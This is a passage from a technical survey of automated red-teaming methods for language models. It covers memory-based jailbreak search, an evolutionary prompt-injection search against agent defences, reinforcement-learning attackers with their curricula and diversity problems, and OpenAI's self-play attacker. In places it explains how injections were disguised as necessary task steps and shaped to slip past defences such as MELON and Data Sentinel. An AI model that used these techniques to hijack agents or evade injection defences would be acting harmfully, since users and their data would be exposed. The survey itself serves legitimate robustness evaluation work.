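PAIR and TAP start from scratch on each request, so they can't reuse a trick that worked on an earlier one. *AutoDAN-Turbo* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) adds a memory. This jailbreak attack first runs an ordinary refinement loop on 50 practice requests and logs every prompt, reply and score. It then picks pairs of attempts in which the second scored higher. A summariser model describes what changed, and the attack saves that description in a library as a named strategy.

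The program files each strategy in the library under the reply that the target gave to the weaker prompt. When the target later gives a similar reply, the program retrieves the strategies that helped most after such replies and adds them to the attacker's instructions. If the best strategy once raised the score by more than 5 points, the attacker is told to use it directly. If the gains were between 2 and 5 points, the attacker may combine several strategies. If they were below 2, it is told to avoid those strategies and try something new.

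With Llama-3-70B as attacker, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on an average of 57.7% of HarmBench requests across eight targets, compared with 26.0% for TAP and 22.8% for PAIR. It reached 88.5% on GPT-4 Turbo. AutoDAN-Turbo had already expanded its strategy library over five rounds of attacks on the same requests, which could have inflated the result, but Liu and colleagues gave the other attacks the same total number of iterations. Its success fell by less than 4% on requests from other datasets, so the strategies seem to be general. Its lead over TAP is less certain, because a later direct comparison by Havaei and colleagues found TAP more effective.

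An attacker with a memory can also keep using a narrow range of strategies. Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, point out that AutoDAN-Turbo found only a few dozen strategies over many trials. Their jailbreak attack draws on about 13,000 tactics and 50,000 harmful requests that other researchers had collected from the internet. The attacker model stays fixed, while a neural network with only a few thousand weights learns which combinations of request and tactics to give it. Over 10,000 attempts on Llama-3-70B, 45.0% succeeded, compared with 8.8% when the same tactics were combined with requests at random. The difference comes from learning which tactics suited the target.

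### An evolutionary search for prompt injections

Nasr and colleagues combined several of these ideas in their search attack on prompt-injection defences. They tested it on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does office tasks with simulated e-mail, calendars and other tools. The attacker tries to make the agent take a particular action, such as sending an e-mail to a stranger.

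The search keeps a database of past attempts. In each round, a controller selects some of the best attempts and some random ones, and passes them to the mutator, a language model (here Gemini 2.5 Pro). The mutator also receives the target's response to each attempt and a score from 1 to 10 from a separate critic model. The mutator then writes eight new candidates, and the program tries them on the target and adds the results to the database.

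The controller sorts candidates into a grid by properties such as length and diversity and keeps only the best one in each cell. If it kept only the highest scores overall, the database could soon fill up with near-copies of one attack. With the grid, a short, mediocre attack can stay in the database alongside a long, successful one and become the starting point for a better attack. The database is also split into several "islands" so that different lines of attack can develop side by side. Nasr and colleagues doubt that these details matter much, since a simpler database did only somewhat worse in a few settings.

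The search could use up to 800 queries per scenario. The table gives the share of scenarios in which the search succeeded, with the median number of queries to the first success in brackets.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama-3.3-70B | GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% (13) | 100% (14) | 75% (58) |
| Prompt sandwiching | 95% (14) | 100% (17) | 69% (38) |
| Spotlighting | 99% (14) | 99% (14) | 47% (73.5) |
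| PIGuard | 71% (46) | 61% (45) | 49% (82) |
| MELON | 89% (20) | 95% (13) | 71% (110) |

Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted from untrusted text. PIGuard is a filter that looks for injections. MELON runs the agent a second time with a dummy task in place of the user's request, and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls.

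The choice of model made more difference than most of the defences. AgentDojo's fixed attack template never worked on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, but the search succeeded against the undefended model in three quarters of the scenarios. The median query counts understate how hard GPT-5 Mini was to attack, because they exclude scenarios in which the search failed. With spotlighting, the search failed in more than half of the scenarios, so the median over all scenarios would exceed 800 queries.

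Searches that had not succeeded after 100 to 200 queries rarely gained much from the remaining queries. Nasr and colleagues ran only one search per scenario, but they expect that running several in parallel would raise the success rate on GPT-5 Mini. This is reasonable because results varied a lot between runs, so the figures for GPT-5 Mini are probably well below its true worst case.

A language model can also use information that a token-level optimiser cannot, such as a description of the defence. The search succeeded in 76% of scenarios on Llama-3.3-70B without any description of MELON, and in 95% when the mutator was given one. With the description, the mutator soon wrote injections that gave the agent different instructions depending on its task, so that MELON's second run looked harmless.

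### What the score contributes

The simplest way to score an attack is by whether it worked. Nasr and colleagues avoided this yes-or-no score because it gives the search almost nothing to learn from until the first success, which makes the search close to random guessing. Suppose three injections fail. The agent ignores the first, reports the second to the user as suspicious, and drafts the e-mail requested by the third but asks for permission before sending it. A yes-or-no score would be zero for all three, but a critic might score them 1, 2 and 7, which would give the search a basis for building on the third.

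The agent's written response is even more useful because it can show why an attempt failed. If the agent asked for permission, the mutator can try to make permission seem unnecessary in the next attempt. A number alone would indicate how close the attempt was, but not what to change.

An attacker that can read the target's replies may gain very little from a fine-grained score. When Mehrotra and colleagues replaced TAP's ten-point scale with a yes-or-no score, success on GPT-4 Turbo went from 84% to 86%, a difference of one request. This suggests that a yes-or-no score is a serious handicap only when it is the attacker's main feedback. However, TAP usually succeeded against GPT-4 Turbo within a few rounds, so the test is weak evidence about long searches on harder targets.

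Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) found something similar for PAIR in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*. They kept the attacker fixed and changed the model that scored its attempts during the search. Better judges picked the most promising prompt more reliably, which raised the success rate when only that prompt counted. ASR@25 hardly changed when a separate judge checked every prompt afterwards, because the quality of the scoring had made little difference to the prompts the attacker wrote.

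An inaccurate judge can still make an attack fail by stopping the search too soon. When Mehrotra and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 Turbo as TAP's evaluator, the success rate against GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84% to 4%, because the weaker model often labelled failed attempts as jailbreaks, which ended the search after about four queries.

### Refining one attempt or making many

An attacker with *N* queries can spend them on independent attempts or use each reply to improve the next attempt. Write *p<sub>j</sub>* for the chance that attempt *j* succeeds after all the earlier ones have failed. The chance of at least one success is then

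$$P_N = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{N} (1 - p_j)$$

When attempts on the same case are independent, *p<sub>j</sub>* stays constant. If it is 2%, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts will succeed is 33%. That chance rises to 92% if the attacker starts at 2% but learns enough from each failure to raise *p<sub>j</sub>* by one percentage point. If the attacker keeps rewording an idea that won't work, *p<sub>j</sub>* falls, and the attacker would do better to start over.

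Early evidence suggested that starting a new line of attempts works better than continuing an existing one. Chao and colleagues found that PAIR succeeded mostly on the first or second attempt in a line, and that it performed worse in lines of more than 50 attempts because the attacker began to repeat itself. They therefore chose 30 lines of three attempts each.

More recent evidence favours refining an attack over making independent attempts. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches at OpenAI, using a fixed attacker, an internal model without refusal training. The attacker had to make a GPT-5-series target disobey instructions from the system or the developer by writing text for a less trusted part of the conversation, such as the user's message. OpenAI classes this as direct prompt injection, even if no outsider is involved. In one version the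 attacker made independent attempts, and in the other it could revise its attack after each response from the target. An attack on a test case succeeded if at least one attempt worked. At the same number of queries, refinement broke the target on more test cases, and its lead grew with more queries.

The two versions differed in more than refinement. The second attacker could also edit its attack in a file, write code to generate variations, and see feedback from judge models and sometimes the target's token probabilities. The experiment therefore measures the value of the whole set-up and cannot isolate how much working in sequence contributed.

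The two results are compatible if newer models make better use of a long history, which seems likely. PAIR's attackers were small open models from 2023, and Vicuna was such an easy target that little was left to find after two attempts. But Nasr and colleagues' search, which used a much stronger mutator, still stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. It is therefore sensible to run several long searches from different starting points. TAP already works a little like this, and its tree search beat 40 independent unbranched searches by a wide margin.

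### The attacker's ability relative to the target's

If the attacker's reasoning drives the search, a more capable model should find more successful attacks. Panfilov and colleagues tested this for jailbreaks with more than 600 attacker-target pairs. They used PAIR, TAP, a set of persuasion techniques and a multi-turn attack on 50 HarmBench requests, with up to 25 attempts per request, and kept the best result for each pair. They measured capability by score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects.

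More capable attackers did better, with a rank correlation above 0.84 between exam score and average success. More capable targets were harder to break. For most targets, the success rate depended on the gap between the two scores. Writing *a* and *t* for the attacker's and target's scores as fractions, Panfilov and colleagues define the gap as

$$\delta = \ln\frac{a}{1-a} - \ln\frac{t}{1-t}$$

and their median fit across targets is

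$$\ln\frac{\mathrm{ASR}}{1-\mathrm{ASR}} = 1.73\,\delta - 0.79$$

An attacker as capable as its target has *δ* = 0 and succeeds on about 31% of requests. The highest-scoring attacker in the study, at 62%, would succeed on about 5% of requests to a target that scores 85%.

*AutoDAN-Turbo* provides some independent evidence that stronger models make better attackers. Liu and colleagues gave different attackers the same library of 21 strategies. When the target was Llama-3-70B, Llama-2-7B succeeded as the attacker on 41.3% of requests and Llama-3-70B on 58.8%, so the stronger model must have applied the strategies better. The difference was much smaller when the target was Llama-2-7B, where the same two attackers succeeded on 27.5% and 33.4% of requests.

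For prompt injection, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) compares attackers on a much newer target, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and gives each attacker the same fixed store of strategies. As an attacker, Gemini 4 Argon outperformed the weaker models. It was better at making the injected action look like a necessary step in the user's task and at wording the injection to avoid suspicion.

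The two studies differ on which abilities matter. In Panfilov and colleagues' experiments, jailbreaking success correlated most strongly with scores on the social-science parts of the exam, which fits the idea that jailbreaks work by persuasion. The study of Gemini 4 Argon links skill at prompt injection to skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Both could be right, since an injection, unlike most jailbreaks, has to fit into a chain of tool calls. But strong models tend to be good at many things, so neither correlation shows what causes success.

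### What this predicts for people

According to the fitted curve, an attacker of fixed ability will succeed less often as targets become more capable. Panfilov and colleagues apply this to people by assuming that a human red-teamer would score 89.8% on MMLU-Pro. By their formula, this person would succeed on about 64% of requests to a target that scores 80%, 31% to a target with the same score as the person, and 11% to a target that scores 95%.

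I would not put much weight on those numbers. An exam score is a crude measure of a person's skill at attacking models, and the curve comes from language models that follow four set methods for at most 25 attempts. People apply what they learn from one target to the next, and they can share it or get help from a language model. Better attack methods also shift the curve, as Panfilov and colleagues found when they fitted each method separately. Near the top of the exam, a few questions can change *δ* considerably, so the forecast is especially unreliable for the strongest targets.

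Safety training can also matter more than general ability. Three Llama 2 models and Llama-3-8B were much harder to break than their exam scores predicted, even for far more capable attackers. Later Llama models returned to the general trend, so a developer cannot rely on capability alone for robustness, or assume that the next model will be as robust as the last.

The forecast's general direction is still plausible. An evaluator who uses the same attacker for years could therefore see success rates fall even if newer models are just as vulnerable. Each new target needs an attacker that is at least as capable.

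### When the attacker refuses

Safety training often makes the most capable models refuse to write jailbreaks, which limits their use as attackers. When Chao and colleagues tried three attackers against Vicuna, GPT-3.5 was the largest but had the lowest success rate, at 69%, compared with 78% for Vicuna itself and 88% for Mixtral. They suspect that GPT-3.5's safety training lowered its score, though it also had more trouble with the required output format. Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026) likewise report in *DACE* that an ordinary chat model refuses too many harmful requests to be a useful attacker, so they first train it on examples of attacks.

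Such a refusal lowers the measured success rate but gives no information about the target. Panfilov and colleagues avoided this by briefly retraining all 22 attackers on about 1,500 harmful examples, which stopped the models from refusing and largely preserved their other abilities. Retraining requires access to the weights, so they could use closed models such as Gemini and Claude only as targets. All of those closed reasoning models outscored every attacker in the study.

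Developers do not have this problem with their own models, since they can use versions without refusal training, as OpenAI did. Outside evaluators usually have to choose between a weaker open model that will cooperate and a stronger closed one that may not. The problem is probably smaller for prompt injection, where the attacker often only has to request an ordinary action such as sending an e-mail. Nasr and colleagues were able to use Gemini 2.5 Pro, a commercial model, as their mutator.

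## Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

Unlike PAIR and TAP, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning stores what it learns about a target in its weights, so it can write an attack for a new case without another search.

*Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to Perez and colleagues, who in 2022 had one language model write test prompts for another and used a classifier to detect harmful replies. Some versions of that system used the classifier's output as a reward to train the attacker. Later attackers are trained in the same loop, with stronger models and better update rules, and are now used for prompt injection as well as jailbreaks.

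### The objective and the update

Write *π<sub>φ</sub>* for an attacker model with weights *φ*, and, as before, *s<sub>i</sub>(x)* for the probability that input *x* makes the target fail on case *i*. Training looks for the weights that maximise

$$J(\phi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi_\phi(\cdot \mid i)}\,[\,s_i(x)\,]$$

This is the attacker's expected ASR with one attempt per case. An average over sampled prompts cannot exceed the success rate of the best prompt, so *J(φ)* is a lower bound on the worst case *V(A)*. The two would be equal if the attacker always wrote the best prompt for each case.

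Most recent attackers use an update rule named group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The program samples a group of *K* prompts for the same case, sends each to the target, and gives prompt *j* a reward *r<sub>j</sub>*, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure. It then computes each prompt's advantage, which measures how much better the prompt did than the rest of its group:

$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \bar r}{\sigma_r + \epsilon}$$

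Here *r̄* and *σ<sub>r</sub>* are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and *ε* is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If 4 of 16 prompts succeed, each success has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If only one succeeds, it has an advantage of about 3.87 and each failure about −0.26.

Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *PISmith*, give the full loss that the update minimises:

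$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\min\big(\rho_j A_j,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_j,\,1-c,\,1+c)\,A_j\big) + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\phi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The ratio *ρ<sub>j</sub>* is the probability that the updated attacker would write prompt *j*, divided by the probability under the attacker that actually wrote it. Reducing the loss raises this ratio for prompts with a positive advantage and lowers it for the others. Clipping removes any gain from raising the ratio above 1 + *c* or lowering it below 1 − *c*, which limits how much a few lucky prompts can change the attacker at once. The last term penalises the attacker for drifting far from the original model.

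All the gradients run through the attacker. The target only has to answer, so the method works with black-box access.

### Training combined with refinement

Nasr and colleagues built an attacker that also revises its attacks during training. In each session, it sends a candidate to the defended target, sees the reply and a score, and writes a new candidate. Each session has five rounds, and its reward is the best of the five scores. The program runs 32 sessions per sample, for a total of 160 candidates, and GRPO compares the sessions with one another. Training therefore rewards good use of feedback as well as good first attempts.

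Nasr and colleagues tested four of their 12 defences with an attacker trained by reinforcement learning. The attacker was a closed model without safety training, and they gave it the methods section of the paper proposing each defence. It almost completely broke RPO and circuit breakers, which protect against jailbreaks. The other two defences protect against prompt injection. StruQ trains a model on examples of injections, and the attacker made the protected model output a chosen word in every case tested. Data Sentinel asks a detector model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the incoming text, and flags the text if the detector fails. The attacker got past the detector every time and made the target model do a different task with over 80% accuracy.

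In the run against Data Sentinel, the target refused the attacker's early prompts and scores stayed uniformly low. Partway through training, the attacker found a few prompts that partly worked and quickly improved on them. An evaluator who had stopped the run before then would have reported that the defence was robust.

Nasr and colleagues got through that stretch by using graded scores, as in their evolutionary search. Here the scores measured how likely the target was to produce the desired text, which requires access to token probabilities. For jailbreaks, they added a classifier's safety score. However, an attacker can learn to exploit flaws in a graded score, and a yes-or-no reward matches the real goal more closely.

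### Learning from rare successes

With a yes-or-no reward, standard GRPO averaged only 5% ASR@1 for prompt injections against Meta-SecAlign-8B, a model trained to resist them, over 13 sets of question-answering, document and coding tasks. Yin and colleagues identify two causes. The attacker overfits to the first few prompts that work, so its output becomes repetitive and it stops finding new ones. Rare successes also have too little influence on the update. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so one success gets only as much weight as the 15 failures in its group combined, though it contains far more information about what works.

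Their method, PISmith, addresses both problems. When the attacker's output becomes too predictable, an added term in the loss rewards variety, and does so more strongly when successes are rare. The second change multiplies the advantage of each successful prompt by

$$\gamma(\bar r) = 1 + (\gamma_{\max} - 1)\,\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{\tau - \bar r}{\tau}\right)$$

With *γ*<sub>max</sub> = 5, a success counts almost five times as much when nearly all other attempts fail, and the extra weight disappears once the mean reward reaches the threshold *τ*. The table shows how each change affects the average ASR@1.

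| Training method | ASR@1 |
|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 5% |
| Extra weight for successes only | 9% |
| Reward for variety only | 57% |
| Both (PISmith) | 87% |

Extra weight is of little use to an attacker that has already stopped exploring, which explains why it helps so much more in combination.

RL-Hammer, which Wen and colleagues introduced in 2025, instead trains the attacker on an undefended and a defended target together, so that at least some attempts succeed. In the same tests it reached an ASR@1 of 48% and an ASR@10 of 70%, compared with 87% and 100% for PISmith. The gap depended heavily on the task. On InjecAgent, a benchmark in which an agent makes one decision about using a tool, both methods had an ASR@10 of 100% against Meta-SecAlign-8B. On questions about long documents, where the user had asked for only the answer, RL-Hammer's ASR@10 was 4% and PISmith's was 99%. PISmith's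 developers ran both methods and may have tuned their own more carefully, but tuning alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

An attacker's success rate also depends on its training tasks. When PISmith trained on one part of AgentDojo, its ASR@10 against GPT-5-nano on the whole benchmark was 38%. Adding tasks from a second benchmark raised this to 75%. The target was the same, so the first attacker had missed about half of the vulnerabilities that the second one found.

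*Learning to Inject* (2026) points out that a reward designed for jailbreaks works poorly for prompt injection, because an agent that is more willing to comply may still make the wrong tool call. Its attacker succeeded 21.88% of the time against the larger Meta-SecAlign-70B, where fixed templates never succeeded. It was competitive with RL-Hammer while using fewer queries and much less access to the target's environment. The 21.88% rate is probably still well below the worst case, since Nasr and colleagues' evolutionary search reached 96% against a Meta-SecAlign model on their own selection of AgentDojo tasks.

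### The cold-start problem

PISmith needs at least an occasional success. If every prompt in a group fails, the mean reward is zero, every advantage is zero, and there is nothing to reinforce. The same happens when every prompt succeeds. Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, therefore call a group informative if it contains at least one success and one failure. When each prompt succeeds independently with probability *s*, the chance of an informative group is

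$$1 - (1-s)^K - s^K$$

With *s* = 0.001 and *K* = 16, this is about 1.6%. The attacker would need about 63 groups, or 1,000 queries, for each group it can learn from. If *s* is a hundred times smaller, it would need about 100,000 queries. Newer models are robust enough that this is a practical obstacle, known as the cold-start problem.

Yin and colleagues demonstrated it on two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6-Luna and the more robust GPT-5.6-Terra. They used AgentDyn, a prompt-injection benchmark with 560 test cases in which an agent manages code repositories, shops online or handles everyday tasks. They trained the attacker, a small open model called Qwen3-4B, only on the code-repository cases. In the evaluation, it wrote ten injections for each of the 560 cases.

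PISmith and RL-Hammer never succeeded when trained directly against these targets. Yin and colleagues then trained the attacker on easier targets first, keeping the same attacker model, training cases and algorithm (PISmith). The table shows ASR@10 for each sequence of targets, with ASR@1 in brackets.

| Training sequence | GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-5.6-Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Final target only | 0% (0%) | 0% (0%) |
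| GPT-4o-mini, then Luna | 1.4% (0.4%) | – |
| GPT-5-nano, then Luna | 87.5% (66.3%) | – |
| GPT-5-nano, then Terra | – | 1.6% (0.9%) |
| GPT-5-nano, then Luna, then Terra | 93.8% (69.6%) | 45.0% (18.3%) |

Starting with an easy target is not enough, because each stage must leave the attacker able to beat the next target at least occasionally. Yin and colleagues check this before each new stage by freezing the attacker and testing it on the next target. After training on GPT-5-nano alone, the attacker failed in all 1,800 attempts on Terra. After the additional stage on Luna, only 1.9% of attempts succeeded, but this was enough for training to raise the ASR@10 to 45.0%.

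Examples of the attackers' output suggest why GPT-4o-mini was such a poor first target. The attacker trained on it wrote blunt commands to abandon the user's task, which more robust models reject. The attacker trained on GPT-5-nano kept the user's task and presented the injected action as a step that had to come first. Injections from later stages had no threats or urgency and read like ordinary descriptions of the work. A crude strategy can succeed so often against a weak target that the attacker never has to learn a better one. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on one test case that Yin and colleagues chose as an illustration.

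### What a trained attacker's zero means

GPT-5.6-Luna was vulnerable in at least 93.8% of 560 cases, but two leading attacks, PISmith and RL-Hammer, never broke it with ten attempts on each case. They failed because of how the attackers were trained. An evaluator who had run only these two attacks could have reported a success rate of zero.

The absence of any successes in 1,800 attempts on Terra has the same ambiguity. Yin and colleagues caution that it does not prove the success probability was zero. If the attempts were independent, the true rate could be as high as about 0.17%, at 95% confidence. The next attacker in the sequence found working prompts for the same frozen model.

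Papers that propose defences sometimes report such failures as evidence of robustness. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that RL-Hammer, after 20 passes through its training data, broke an undefended Llama-3.1-8B but not the version with the proposed defence. The attack's success on the undefended model shows that the software worked, but not that the attacker ever received a reward from the defended model. Without a reward, it could not adapt to the defence.

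When a trained attacker fails, the report should include how often it succeeded during training. If it never succeeded, its failure is little more informative than that of an untrained attacker. If it succeeded often enough to learn and then stopped improving over a long run, its failure is better evidence that the target is robust, though the attacker may still have settled on a poor strategy.

### Attacking models it never trained on

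The attacker that finished its training on Terra also worked on six models that were not used in its training. The table shows its results on AgentDyn.

| Target | ASR@1 | ASR@10 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 71.4% | 95.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B-SecOPD | 49.0% | 87.1% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 21.4% | 47.3% |
| Muse-Spark-1.2 | 14.2% | 35.5% |
| GLM-5.3-flash | 7.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini-3.6-flash | 6.6% | 21.8% |

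Before training, the same attacker model had failed completely on five of these targets and had an ASR@10 of 0.2% on Meta's Muse-Spark-1.2. The Qwen model's developers had trained it specifically to withstand adaptive prompt injections.

Yin and colleagues continued the attacker's training against Muse-Spark-1.2, which raised its ASR@10 on that model from 35.5% to 82.3%. The transferred attacker had therefore missed more than half of the cases that a specialised one could break. Meta had reported that the next version, Muse-Spark-1.3, resisted prompt injection better, but the specialised attacker reached 73.9% on it without further training, compared with 22.0% for the attacker trained on Terra.

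Transfer between tasks was less even. Against GPT-6-Luna, the ASR@10 was 80.0% on the code-repository cases, where the attacker had trained, and 15.0% on the shopping cases. An attacker that practised on the test cases can still establish a lower bound on vulnerability, because a working attack proves the vulnerability however the attacker found it. But to estimate how an attacker will do on new tasks, an evaluator should use the cases it did not practise on.

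A transferred attacker also provides a starting point for training against a new target. Yin and colleagues could not afford a training run against GPT-5.6-Sol, the most robust model in its family, but the Terra attacker had an ASR@10 of 7.3% on Sol. This is weak but promising, because the attacker that eventually broke 45.0% of cases on Terra had started at a similar level.

### Collapse onto a few strategies

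The objective *J(φ)* does not reward variety. If one prompt has the highest success rate, an attacker maximises its expected reward by writing that prompt every time, and trained attackers often come close to doing so.

In *Stable-GFlowNet*, Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026) counted the distinct attacks that each attacker found when trying to elicit harmful replies. The attacker could request anything harmful, with no fixed list of test cases. They took 1,024 prompts from each attacker and grouped the successful ones by similarity of meaning. An attacker trained with PPO, an older reinforcement-learning method, succeeded on 91.7% of attempts against a small Qwen model, but its successful prompts amounted to only about three distinct attacks.

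Collapse makes repeated attempts less useful. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, ten independent attempts have a 97% chance of at least one success, but ten copies of the same prompt, sent to a target that always answers the same way, still have only a 30% chance. A collapsed attacker can also fail suddenly when a developer blocks the strategy it relies on. After Kwon and colleagues trained the target to refuse prompts from a different attacker, the PPO attacker's success rate fell to 0.03%, while a more varied attacker still succeeded on 22.5% of attempts.

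The simplest remedy is a bonus for prompts that differ from earlier ones. In Kwon and colleagues' test, adding one to PPO reduced the success rate to 36.8% and produced only about four distinct attacks. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026), a similar bonus made some attackers both more varied and more successful on new goals, but training became less stable and some runs collapsed, producing very poor attackers.

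Generative flow networks change the objective itself. They train the attacker to write each prompt *x* with a probability proportional to its reward:

$$\pi_\phi(x) = \frac{R(x)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{x} R(x)$$

A prompt with a reward of 0.9 should then appear three times as often as one with a reward of 0.3, and the weaker prompt remains in use. The difficulty is *Z*, the sum of the rewards of all possible prompts. The usual method learns an estimate of it during training, and a bad estimate can make the attacker collapse anyway. Kwon and colleagues avoid the estimate by comparing two prompts at a time:

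$$\mathcal{L}(x_1, x_2) = \left[\log\frac{\pi_\phi(x_1)}{\pi_\phi(x_2)} - \log\frac{R(x_1)}{R(x_2)}\right]^2$$

*Z* is the same for both prompts, so it cancels. The new version also ignores pairs with nearly equal rewards, where the difference may be noise, and excludes gibberish, which the classifier often rewards by mistake. The ordinary flow network found about 18 distinct attacks and the new version found 134, both with success rates above 90%.

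Those counts depend on how one defines a distinct attack. Yun and colleagues found that an ordinary flow network's prompts could score as varied on the usual measure of sentence similarity even when most of them belonged to one category of harm. In one run, the attacker found an easy weakness and explored many versions of it, and the examples they give from that run all ask for a person's home address in different ways.

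Yun and colleagues address this by periodically retraining the target to refuse the attacks found so far, then restarting the attacker from its original weights. The old attacks stop earning rewards, so the restarted attacker has to find different ones. Five such rounds added about 6% to the training time. A target retrained on the ordinary flow network's prompts still failed on 31% of the new method's prompts, while a target retrained on the new method's prompts failed on 0.07% of the ordinary flow network's prompts.

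This method trains the target as well as the attacker. A prompt that breaks a later version counts toward the lower bound on the original's vulnerability only if it also breaks the original, so an evaluator has to test the collected attacks on the original. Most of them will probably work there, because the later versions have had more safety training.

Training against many models at once is another way to get varied attacks. When Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI trained an early attacker against a single model, it often converged on a narrow class of attacks. They then trained one against nine frozen models with different weaknesses and tested the attacks it found for each model on the other eight. Many did not transfer, which suggests that the attacker had learned to tailor its attacks to each model.

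### Goals the attacker did not train on

An attacker can also become too specialised in the kinds of harm it trains on. Padmakumar and colleagues at NVIDIA tried to train an attacker that writes a prompt to achieve any harmful goal described to it. This is closer to jailbreaking than to prompt injection, because the attacker writes the user's message, though the goals included problems with generated code as well as the usual harmful requests.

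For each goal, a large language model wrote specific examples, possible disguises and a checklist for judging success. The attacker, Qwen3-8B, then trained on about 36,000 combinations of examples and disguises. A prompt received a reward of 1 if it succeeded, 0 if it failed, and −0.2 if bad formatting kept the program from extracting an attack.

Training helped the best attacker much more on goals it had trained on than on new ones. Its success rate rose from 33.9% to 85% on the training goals and from 20.9% to 29.4% on new goals.

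Part of the difference comes from how the attacks were scored. A judge model with a checklist scored the familiar goals, while separate detection programs scored the new ones. For some new goals, the description given to the attacker no longer matched what the detector looked for, so every attack scored zero. The attacker was probably also overfitting, because success on some new goals peaked early and then declined with further training. An evaluator who wants a tight bound for a particular kind of harm should include that harm in the attacker's training.

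Safety-trained models can refuse to write attacks. Padmakumar and colleagues used Qwen3-8B, which had been through safety training, without first removing its refusals. Rewarding successful attacks was enough to make it a useful attacker.

### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

GPT-Red, OpenAI's attacker, combines many of these methods at a far larger scale. It began as GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, and trained through self-play, learning alongside the models it attacks, which Wallace and colleagues call defenders. Most of the training was on prompt injection, and a smaller share was on jailbreaks. One iteration for an injection hidden in outside material works as follows.

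1. The program selects a task, such as searching the web or editing code, and one of the defenders.
2. It chooses a place where an outsider could plausibly insert text, usually a tool's response, and gives the attacker a goal, such as sending a private key to an outside address.
3. The attacker tests drafts on the defender with a query tool, the one from the refinement experiment in the previous section, and submits a final attack. The drafts do not count towards the reward.
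4. Programs and judge models check whether the attack is valid. An invalid attack earns nothing.
5. The program inserts a valid attack, and the defender continues its task from that point.
6. The attacker earns a reward if it achieves its goal. The defender earns one for resisting and completing the user's task, so it gains nothing by simply refusing to work.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

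The validity checks limit the attacker to what a realistic outsider could do. The attacker may change one tool response or a few unprivileged files, but not the user's own settings or the tool itself. In the jailbreak tasks, the checks reject prompts that already contain the harmful content and ask only for a translation, because the answer would give the user nothing new. Without such rules, training could produce an attacker that succeeds very often without exposing any of the target's weaknesses.

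Self-play also provides a curriculum. In a smaller experiment, the attacker's success rate rose when it found a new strategy, fell as the defender learned to resist it, and rose again with the next one. The attacker began with simple commands to ignore earlier instructions and only later produced more elaborate attacks, such as text that imitates the defender's own reasoning. Later versions of the attacker were better than earlier ones against almost every version of the defender, so the attacker had kept its old skills while learning new ones.

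For the full run, the defenders included OpenAI's most robust earlier models. The company also mixed in ordinary training tasks to preserve GPT-Red's general abilities. The run used about as much compute as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent production GPT-5 model, which made it the largest safety training run any developer had described.

### Using GPT-Red on a frozen model

To evaluate a finished model, OpenAI freezes the weights of both GPT-Red and the model. GPT-Red receives a goal and a description of the situation, tests drafts through the query tool, and submits an attack. It can still adapt within its context. This makes it a strong version of the language-model search in the previous section, one that has learned through training which strategies to try and how to use the replies.

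The training seems to help most on difficult cases. Wallace and colleagues gave GPT-Red and GPT-5.5, which lacked this training, the same tools and ten data-theft tasks against a coding agent based on GPT-5.4 mini. The two models progressed at a similar rate on the easy tasks, then GPT-5.5 stalled while GPT-Red continued to find attacks. GPT-Red also practised on a simulation of an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, then attacked the real system and achieved all three of its goals, which included cutting an item's price to 50 cents and cancelling another customer's order. In one set of prompt-injection scenarios, GPT-Red found more attacks than human red-teamers had.

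OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, then used GPT-Red to evaluate it. In scenarios held out of training, GPT-Red's average success rate fell with each new model, to below 4% for GPT-5.6. This shows progress against GPT-Red, but the rate is probably a loose lower bound on worst-case vulnerability, because GPT-5.6 had specifically learned to resist this attacker's strategies. For example, GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of attacks that imitate the target's reasoning, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1.

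Yin and colleagues' results support this reading. Their attacker was a tiny model by comparison, with a different training history. It succeeded within ten attempts in 93.8% of cases against GPT-5.6-Luna and 45.0% against GPT-5.6-Terra. These results do not contradict OpenAI's, because the tasks and counting methods differ and OpenAI's figure may refer to a more robust member of the family. Together, the results show that GPT-5.6 models could resist most of GPT-Red's attacks in one setting and still be highly vulnerable to a different attacker in another.

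Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-Red has had less training on images, jailbreaks and multi-turn attacks, so a low success rate in those areas would be weaker evidence of a model's robustness than a low rate on ordinary prompt injections.

An evaluator who cares about only one frozen model might get a tighter lower bound on its worst-case vulnerability by continuing to train the attacker against that model. Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender and found that it improved mainly against that defender and got worse against others. This was a disadvantage for OpenAI, which wanted a reusable attacker, but it doesn't matter when the bound is for a single model.

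## Skilled human red-teamers

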